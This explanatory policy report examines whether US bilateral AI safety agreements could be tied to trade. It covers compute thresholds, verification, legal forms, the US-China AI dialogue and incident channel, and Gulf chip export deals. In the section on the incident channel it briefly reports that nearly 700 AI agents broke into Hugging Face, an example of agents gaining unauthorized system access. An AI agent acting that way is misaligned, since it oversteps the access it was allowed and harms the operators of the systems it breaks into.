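# Bilateral AI safety agreements with verifiable benchmarks tied to trade: feasibility and precedents

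## What would an AI safety agreement tied to trade consist of?

An AI safety agreement tied to trade is a pact between two governments. Each promises to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do and can check whether the other keeps its promise, and the terms of trade between them depend on the results. Those terms could be tariffs, AI chip sales or market access. No known agreement fits this description, although its parts exist separately. In September 2026, for example, a summit between the United States and China produced both a channel for handling AI incidents and a renewed pledge to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* mentions no link between the two.

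The closest proposal is the Secure Chips Agreement, described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) and modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Member states would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency, and they could reconsider once that state complied. The proposal combines an obligation, a way to verify it and a trade penalty, but it is designed for many states rather than two.

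### The technology and the trade instruments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text, images and code through a network of adjustable numbers, which software changes little by little to improve the network's output. The processing power this takes is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

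Training a frontier AI model requires a large physical facility. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round number for recent hardware, would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that has appeared in US rules. Ten thousand such chips would take just under four months, and they would need a building and a supply of electricity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, found that most proposals for AI agreements start from compute. One reason is that outsiders can detect and count it. Another is that more compute tends to produce a more capable model. Because this is only an observed tendency, compute can do little more than serve as a first filter for models that may be dangerous.

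AI chips are processors that carry out very many of these operations in parallel. Few firms make them, because each step of production needs machinery and experience that take years and tens of billions of dollars to acquire. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments can therefore decide who gets the chips. They do so through export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. In November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under a US licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

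A tariff is a tax that importers pay on goods at the border. The World Trade Organization administers the main global trade rules. Under its most-favoured-nation rule, a member that lowers a tariff for one member must generally lower it for all. The main exception is for free-trade areas. Unless an exception applies, a tariff cut that rewards one country for its conduct on AI would also go to members that had promised nothing.

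### The four parts

An AI safety agreement tied to trade would consist of an obligation, a benchmark with a threshold, a verification method and a trade consequence. For example, two states could agree to test every model above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP before its release. Each state would cut tariffs on a list of the other's goods by ten percentage points, but only for as long as inspectors could confirm that the tests were taking place.

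The obligation here is to test before release, and its wording determines whether anyone can prove a breach. US law requires that security agreements between companies and CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A negotiator of such agreements applied these criteria, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, to the voluntary accord that President Trump and six US technology companies signed in September 2026. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" put controls in place, which nobody can prove false, whereas a government lawyer would write that each company "will" or "shall" do so.

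The promise in the example may be well drafted, but it commits the states only to testing, so a developer could still release a model that did badly. A stricter agreement would make the next step depend on the test result. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would have to pause the development of any model that public testing bodies judged to pose an unacceptable risk.

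A benchmark is any agreed measure of compliance, and a threshold is the value at which an obligation or a trade consequence begins. The example has two thresholds. The first is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at which a model falls under the duty. The second applies to the share of those models tested before release, and it is set at 100 per cent, so a single untested release puts the tariff cut at risk. Negotiators who want to allow for a late test or an honest mistake would have to write the allowance down beforehand.

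The compute figure is open to dispute as well. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the example. The higher figure comes from a Biden administration reporting rule that President Trump has revoked. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Under these proposals, the thresholds would also be revised regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

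Verification lets each party check that the other is keeping its promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which uses a pact between the United States and China as its guiding case, says verification should "make it difficult to lie without getting caught". In the example, inspectors would visit the developers' premises, read the test records and compare the model that was tested with the model on sale. They would also have to rule out large undeclared training runs, which is harder. A government might use satellites and other monitoring tools of its own for this, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. Without such checks, states may refuse to cooperate at all because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a party that complies alone can put itself at a disadvantage while barely reducing the risk.

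Verification can reveal a breach but does not punish it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not cover enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that could show whether their owner keeps to agreed rules, describes pacts that rest on verification alone, where states respond to a breach "through other channels". Trade would be one such channel. If an agreement cut tariffs by ten percentage points on $10 billion of goods a year, importers would save $1 billion a year in duties. If inspectors reported an untested release or were denied access, a snapback clause would restore the old tariff without a new negotiation.

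Carrying out the threat also hurts the state that makes it, because its own importers pay the higher duty. Under a "chips for safety" bargain, one government would instead ease its export controls on AI chips in return for safety commitments. This reward would be harder to withdraw than a tariff cut. The government could restore a tariff overnight, but it could only stop further chip deliveries, not recall chips that had already left the country.

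An agreement without a consequence for noncompliance would resemble the White House accord with the six companies, which provides for an outside auditor but states no means of holding anyone liable, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues for keeping US-China safety talks separate from economic competition because existential risks should not become bargaining chips.

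### Safety commitments and security conditions

Governments often use the term "AI safety" for two different promises. A safety commitment is a promise to limit harm from AI systems, such as the promise to test in the example. A security condition is a promise to keep chips, models or data away from third parties, and it has no bearing on whether a model is safe. A party can keep either promise without the other, since a country could guard every imported chip but use the chips to train a model that nobody tests, and a company could carefully test a model that it had trained on smuggled chips.

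CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced US chips in third-country data centres. A data-centre operator who agrees to keep such customers out accepts a security condition, which excludes Chinese developers however careful they are.

Security and safety conditions overlap when it comes to protecting models from theft. Many proposals for safety agreements would require developers to provide this protection, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. Under the definition above, that is a security condition, though it serves safety. The two kinds of condition are otherwise mostly separate, so a deal that exchanges chips for well-guarded data centres is a better precedent for the method of exchange than for the promise to make models safe.

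### Legal form

In international law, "treaty" means any binding agreement between states. In US usage, it generally means only an agreement that has the Senate's consent (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2023). The descriptions below use the US meaning.

| Form | Who must agree on the US side | Binding under international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The President and two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, 1968 |
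| Executive agreement with Congress | The President and both houses, through ordinary legislation | Yes | North American Free Trade Agreement, 1992 |
| Executive agreement by the President alone | The President, within his constitutional powers | Yes | Vietnam Peace Agreement, 1973 |
| Memorandum of understanding | The executive branch | Depends on the text | Planned US-China memorandum on military crisis communications, 2026 |
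| Leaders' statement | The President | Normally no; it carries moral and political weight | Trump-Xi understanding on military AI, 2026 |

A President can also conclude an executive agreement under the authority of an earlier treaty. Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90 per cent of US international agreements. An agreement titled "memorandum" can still be binding, because State Department officials generally presume that an agreement binds unless its text provides otherwise. Some provisions of binding agreements need an act of Congress before US courts will enforce them.

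A leaders' statement is the quickest and loosest form of agreement. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

A pact on AI and trade would be hard to fit into any one of these forms. The United States has traditionally put arms-control commitments into treaties, although the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons went through both houses of Congress instead. The Senate has declared that it will consider militarily significant limits on US armaments only as treaties. Large trade deals, however, have usually gone through both houses. The drafters of a joint pact would have to choose between these routes, and the two-thirds Senate vote that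 a treaty requires is a high threshold for a tariff schedule.

### Three kinds of pair

The relative importance of the four parts depends on which two governments are involved. Rivals, which in practice means the United States and China, have the most to gain from restraining each other but trust each other the least. An agreement between them would therefore depend almost entirely on verification, and inspectors would want to enter the laboratories that each side most wants to keep closed. After the September 2026 summit, Trump claimed a US lead of at least a year and told reporters, according to CBS News, "I'm not looking to open it up."

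A chip seller and a chip buyer, such as the United States and a Gulf state, are less equal. The buyer cannot easily find chips of the same quality elsewhere, so the seller can set conditions and insist on checks without accepting any itself. This makes an agreement easier to reach but less reciprocal. The seller is likely to worry first about where the chips end up, so its conditions would mainly concern security.

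Allies can do without much of the inspection. The British and US AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, have jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In principle, the two countries could easily move from joint testing to mutual recognition, under which each accepts tests by the other's approved bodies. It is less clear that either would block a close partner's products over a missed test.

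### Two parties or many

Two governments have fewer objections to settle than twenty, and enforcement is simpler. If one breaks the pact, the other knows who is responsible and can withdraw trade terms from that party alone. In a large pact, each member would rather someone else take the losses from punishing an important customer. Some of the proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat a two-state treaty as more feasible in the short term. The campaign group PauseAI, for instance, prioritizes the United States and China, followed by the European Union. Other researchers doubt that governments will reach any formal agreement soon, because the main powers are rivals and ratification is slow.

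A bilateral agreement would not cover AI development in other countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even at home, because people can use a model across borders and the effects of accidents or misuse can also cross them. An agreement between two countries would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since a developer could move its training to a third country or rent compute there. The high cost of training would limit development elsewhere only temporarily. The paper cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, which many governments and companies outside the agreement could afford.

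The two parties could use trade to encourage other states to join. In one design in the review, an international body certifies states that meet common standards, and a state keeps its certificate only if it restricts trade in AI products with states that lack one. Scholefield and colleagues think this rule could give others a powerful incentive to join if the United States and China both adopted it. Two states with smaller economies could hardly expect the same effect, since outsiders would lose much less by staying out.

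## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and is any of it tied to trade?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and to keep humans involved in certain military decisions. In 2026 they also agreed in outline to cut tariffs and extended a trade truce. The same officials handled much of this, sometimes in the same meetings, but no published text makes a trade term depend on conduct in AI, or an AI commitment depend on trade.

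### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California that their experts should meet. The White House (2024) said the two sides exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that the US also raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The talks ended without a joint statement, a joint project or any new rules. Both China-US Focus (2024) and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describe this outcome as unsurprising.

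Both sides signalled interest in a second round, but none took place for two years. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames the make-up of the delegations. It says the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The White House's list of participants only partly supports this. The Chinese side included the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office, but also the ministries for science and for industry and the internet regulator. Rivalry is at least as likely a cause. China was determined to narrow the US lead in AI, according to an AFP report in TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, and little cooperation followed.

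The exception came in Lima in November 2024, when the two presidents declared the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with this result. MacCarthy and Schonander see it as looser than a formal agreement. They say that each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, that neither made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the negotiators settled only when and where to announce it. If they are right, the declaration shows that the two countries can state a shared policy on AI, but it is a poor precedent for a bargain because neither side gave anything up to get the other's promise.

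### Beijing, May 2026

The talks resumed after the US developer Anthropic showed how dangerous a new AI model could be. On 7 April 2026, it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities, and that people could misuse a model from any country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

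After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This is a security condition rather than a safety commitment. China gave a more modest account on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

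Press claims that Trump and Xi signed an AI "safety pact" in Beijing are therefore mistaken. Bessent was describing something the two countries would set up later, and Guo was describing talks that had not yet begun. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), has no item on AI, although it includes details as minor as the registration of beef plants. According to aisafetychina, Bessent nevertheless counted the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment.

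### Washington, September 2026

The new dialogue began a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry said it was held during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired the dialogue.

The summit produced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a communication channel for SI incidents. Both appear in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l waterways*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass humans, but Trump uses "super intelligence"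 for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake.

China's foreign ministry listed the same dialogue and channel among eight points of consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House reported that both countries had agreed to use the new term for AI, but the Chinese ministry wrote that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept using "artificial intelligence". The name matters little, but the disagreement shows a weakness of issuing separate statements instead of a joint text, since each government can describe what it agreed to in its own way.

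Xi and Trump also differed in tone. Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

The incident channel is the most practical of the AI items, but neither government has explained how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has defined which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then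 need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably need technical staff to run the channel.

The choice of threshold would greatly affect which incidents are reported. Triolo suggests that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might trigger a notification by gaining unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a break-in that caused little damage might go unreported.

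Even with a precise threshold, each government would depend on the other to report its own accidents. If an accident stayed inside a Chinese or US laboratory, the other government might never find out that it should have been warned. By the Shenzhen summit in November, the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore a notification mechanism, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and its scope was still unclear.

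### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Of everything the two governments have raised, this comes closest to the testing requirement an AI safety agreement might contain. But sharing testing methods would not commit either government to using them or to holding back a model that fails.

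Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep the technology under human control. The readout includes no specific commitment on AI and does not mention the military.

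Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that China, Russia and the United States issued a declaration on nuclear risks the day the two presidents met, so Trump and Xi could have put this agreement in writing too.

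Bessent also worded the understanding differently in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. An army that let AI choose targets in a minor skirmish would break the first version but not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves every target or that a commander approves an entire operation once. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands. The Lima statement covers much less, but it specifies the decision a human must make.

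Trump's account of the summit differs from the Chinese readout, which mentions no guardrails. He told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that the two presidents "didn't get into the definition". Both quotations come from a secondary report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Until one of the governments defines the guardrails, the phrase expresses a shared interest in AI safety but no commitment that either country could break.

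Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would not accept much more. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. On 20 November he was open to joint safeguards with China, but he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." China's foreign ministry, by contrast, said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside the talks with Washington. Both governments thus accept direct talks but disagree about whether global rules should follow.

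### How far each AI item goes

None of the AI items has an agreed benchmark, a verification method or a consequence for a breach. The only measurable promise is that the two governments were to hold the next round of the dialogue by November 2026. The table lists what negotiators would have to settle before anyone could measure compliance with the rest.

| AI item | Form | What a benchmark would need |
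|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Statement by both leaders | A rule on what counts as human control |
| Keeping models from non-state actors, May 2026 | Bessent's account of a planned protocol | A list of covered models and required protections |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September 2026 | Separate statements by the two governments | A result to be reached, beyond meeting |
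| Incident channel, September 2026 | Separate statements by the two governments | A threshold for notification |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Bessent's stated expectation | A minimum set of tests and a duty to run them |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's account of the leaders' talks | Definitions of "major" and "involved" |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's account of the leaders' talks | A list of the guardrails |

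Nothing in the form of these commitments suggests that either government meant to bind itself under international law. Both governments have confirmed, in similar terms, the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons and the September 2026 commitment on the incident channel. These two carry more political weight than the Shenzhen items, whose details come only from US officials.

### Tariffs, purchases and the truce

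The trade agreements are more detailed. They build on a truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The truce held back tariffs for a year and suspended Chinese export controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

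At the May summit they also created a Board of Trade, a joint body that manages trade in "non-sensitive goods". In September the board agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (Indian Defense News, 2026) lists farm products, fish, wood, cosmetics and medical devices among the US exports, and toys, small appliances and children's car seats among the Chinese exports. The White House described the board as operational in September, but China's commerce ministry said its first meeting took place by video on 13 November. According to BigGo Finance, officials were still choosing the goods at the time of the Shenzhen summit, and the two countries had no final agreement on the cuts. Until the cuts take effect, they are of little use as a reward that one side could suspend.

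China also made purchase commitments. It plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of US coal in both 2027 and 2028. According to the May fact sheet, it will buy at least $17 billion of US farm products a year through 2028, prorated for 2026, on top of earlier promises to buy soybeans. It also approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. Like the targets in the 2020 Phase One trade deal, these promises include amounts that officials can compare with customs and sales records, but no AI item has anything similar.

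### Does either track depend on the other?

In practice, the AI dialogue and the trade talks are closely linked. China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue of 2026 under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, and officials prepared the next round under it too, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent and He lead both sets of talks. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could lose its forum and its chairmen, even though no clause required that.

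A legal link would require a text stating, for example, that the tariff cuts last only as long as both countries report AI incidents. The May fact sheet does not deal with AI, and the September commitments on AI and tariffs are separate items with no condition linking them. Xi's appeals for better communication on trade and on AI are also separate in the Shenzhen readout. Bessent treated the incident channel and the Board of Trade as separate subjects in his speech of 10 November, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

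The closest thing to a link between AI and trade is some general diplomatic language. The White House wrote in September that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Guo, the Chinese spokesperson, later called the AI dialogue integral to that relationship. China may therefore see progress on AI and progress on trade as parts of the same improvement in relations. But this language specifies no tariffs or AI obligations, so neither government could cite it to justify withdrawing a particular trade benefit.

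Some of the trade track is conditional. In May, China's commerce ministry described tariff cuts "at equivalent scales", as quoted in Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026). This is ordinary trade reciprocity, in which each country cuts tariffs in return for the other's cuts.

The board's remit would also make it hard to bring AI into its tariff negotiations. The think tank CFR reads "non-sensitive goods" as excluding AI, export controls and advanced semiconductors, the product most obviously connected to AI. The May summit did not address chip controls either, partly because China felt less urgency about getting relief from them as it built up its own industry, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026).

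A chip dispute in November tested how separate the AI and trade talks are. The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. Two days later Trump and Xi met as planned, and both sets of talks continued. This suggests that a setback over chips does not automatically halt either set of talks, although a few days are too short to show how China would respond once the rules took full effect. Bessent and He could also have reached a private understanding that does not appear in the published texts.

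### The next round and the Miami summit

The two governments confirmed 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the round took place, and no result is publicly known. The leaders' summit in Shenzhen was probably not a substitute for it, since officials scheduled the dialogue for eight days after the summit. In September, before the date was set, The Korea Times had guessed that the promised "next exchange" meant the summit.

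Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government is known to have announced that AI will be on the agenda. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI, and on 20 November Trump said he hoped for a comprehensive trade agreement. The truce expires a few weeks after the Miami summit, so renewing it would give negotiators an early opportunity to write an AI condition into a trade text. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow.

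## Do existing chip deals already exchange market access for verified conduct?

The United States already exchanges access to AI chips for promises about conduct, most openly with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). These promises mainly concern investment and keeping chips away from China, and none of the published terms requires a developer to test a model before release. The checks vary widely. An independent laboratory must test H200 chips bound for China before they leave the United States, whereas G42, the UAE's leading AI company, has been able to buy the most advanced chips without a licence since July 2026.

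### The US-UAE framework

The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, it includes a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the start of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, which must meet "robust US security standards". According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), published by the law and policy journal Just Security, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a one-gigawatt centre would hold about 350,000.

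In return, the United States wanted investment. The Commerce Department's statement mentions only an Emirati programme of investment in US digital infrastructure and a promise to make such investments easier. It contains no ratio, although commentators often describe the deal as chips in exchange for matching investment in US data centres. Just Security reports that the department approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its pledges. Investment therefore seems to have been a real condition, but without a published target, nobody outside the two governments can tell how much was required.

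The two governments also promised to set up a working group within 30 days to "implement, monitor and assess progress". The statement does not specify what either side could do if the group found that the other had fallen short.

### Licences, deliveries and the July 2026 upgrade

The chips were slow to arrive. The Commerce Department issued the first licences in October 2025. In November it allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy chips for themselves. The limit was 35,000 for each country, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years.

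These sales came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security reports that Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, but that only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July 2026.

Selling in small batches is a sensible way to enforce a security condition, because the seller can refuse the next order. There is little sign that the United States used the delay for this purpose. Just Security attributes the delay to disagreements within the US government, including State Department concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and reports no failed inspection.

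In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category for close US partners. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2026), Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies no longer need individual licences to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE. All other buyers there still need them.

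The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become US companies or apply again. An expiry date is easier for BIS to use than a snapback clause, because BIS can let the approval lapse without proving a breach.

BIS gave several reasons for the upgrade, including the UAE's help in the US war against Iran, its investments in the United States and its commitment to effective export controls. The export control commitment is a security condition, but BIS published no score or inspection result to show how well the UAE had met it.

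Other Gulf states have not received the same treatment. Humain announced in October 2026 that it would add about 27,000 Nvidia chips, but the Saudi plans still depend on US export approvals, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Qatar obtained a deal on 23 November, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values at tens of billions of dollars. The deal covers 300,000 chips, more than eight times the number that either the UAE or Saudi Arabia could buy under the 2025 approvals.

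### How anyone would know that G42 complies

G42 calls its compliance system for US chips the Regulated Technology Environment. Some Emirati companies built such systems to meet US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion under earlier licences, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited to Approved Entities* (2026). To meet such requirements, an operator has to account for the chips, through inventories or technical checks on their location, and know which customers use them remotely. Remote use is harder to track because a Chinese company could rent processing power in Abu Dhabi without any chip crossing a border.

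On the US side, BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Little of what they find is likely to become public, because US law generally keeps export licensing information confidential. The July rule does not name G42's system or make chip access depend on an audit of it. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on what G42 and the two governments choose to disclose.

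Just Security argues that the upgrade weakened oversight because the limits on Chinese remote access were in export licences that no longer apply. The UAE also appears to have made no new security commitments in return. This criticism has weakened since July, because BIS restricted remote access in November by amending its separate rules on end uses and end users, which it had already said still apply to approved buyers. G42 therefore needs to monitor its Chinese customers again, but under a general rule rather than conditions in its own licences.

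### Ownership as a substitute for inspection

The demand that G42 "become a US company" puzzled export-control specialists, who told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such language (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). BIS has not defined the phrase. G42 might satisfy it by registering in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to US investors. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring the company.

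US ownership also matters in the other chip arrangements. The eight US companies on the UAE list are listed with no expiry date. Up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips will go to American-owned data centres, and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company. An owner's nationality is much easier to check than what happens inside a data centre. US ownership also gives US courts and regulators direct power over the operator.

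An ownership condition can be hard for the buyer to accept. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments use its computing power while keeping legal and political control over it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer, because US authorities with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold abroad. A government that refused foreign ownership might still accept foreign inspectors, so requiring ownership could rule out deals that inspection would allow.

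### Did private interests shape the Gulf approvals?

Critics suspect that the approvals rewarded more than compliance. According to Just Security, the November 2025 licences came after the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business started by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The journal adds that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may have helped the UAE win the July upgrade. The timing raises a fair question about a conflict of interest, but it does not prove that the purchase influenced a licensing decision.

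The official justification in the July rule is based on military cooperation, trade and Emirati export controls. It does not address the family's business ties. There are also commercial explanations that involve no personal gain. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and holds stakes in several leading US AI developers. Microsoft has invested in G42 and wants it to keep its access to chips.

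Without a published benchmark, it is difficult to tell whether the licence was a reward for good security, for investment or for political friendship. If BIS had announced its requirements for G42 beforehand and then released the results, critics could have checked the approval against those results.

### Selling chips to China for a share of the revenue

The United States has also charged companies for permission to export chips to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H20. In December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. This is collected as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States for security checks, according to a Washington Post report cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips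 to Chinese military firms*. These payments do not require Chinese buyers to change their behaviour.

The H200 licences do have other conditions, and these are the most precise in any of the chip deals. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews an application case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse, if the chip falls below thresholds for memory speed and total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines the number of operations a chip can carry out each second with the length of the numbers it handles. The TPP threshold is 21,000, and an H200 scores about 16,000.

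The total processing performance of a product sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product. If US customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau together could receive at most 500,000.

An independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before every shipment. It may test a sample it selects itself, and it must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who use it then lose the more favourable review until they find another. An AI safety agreement could copy this arrangement so that whoever runs the tests has no stake in the result.

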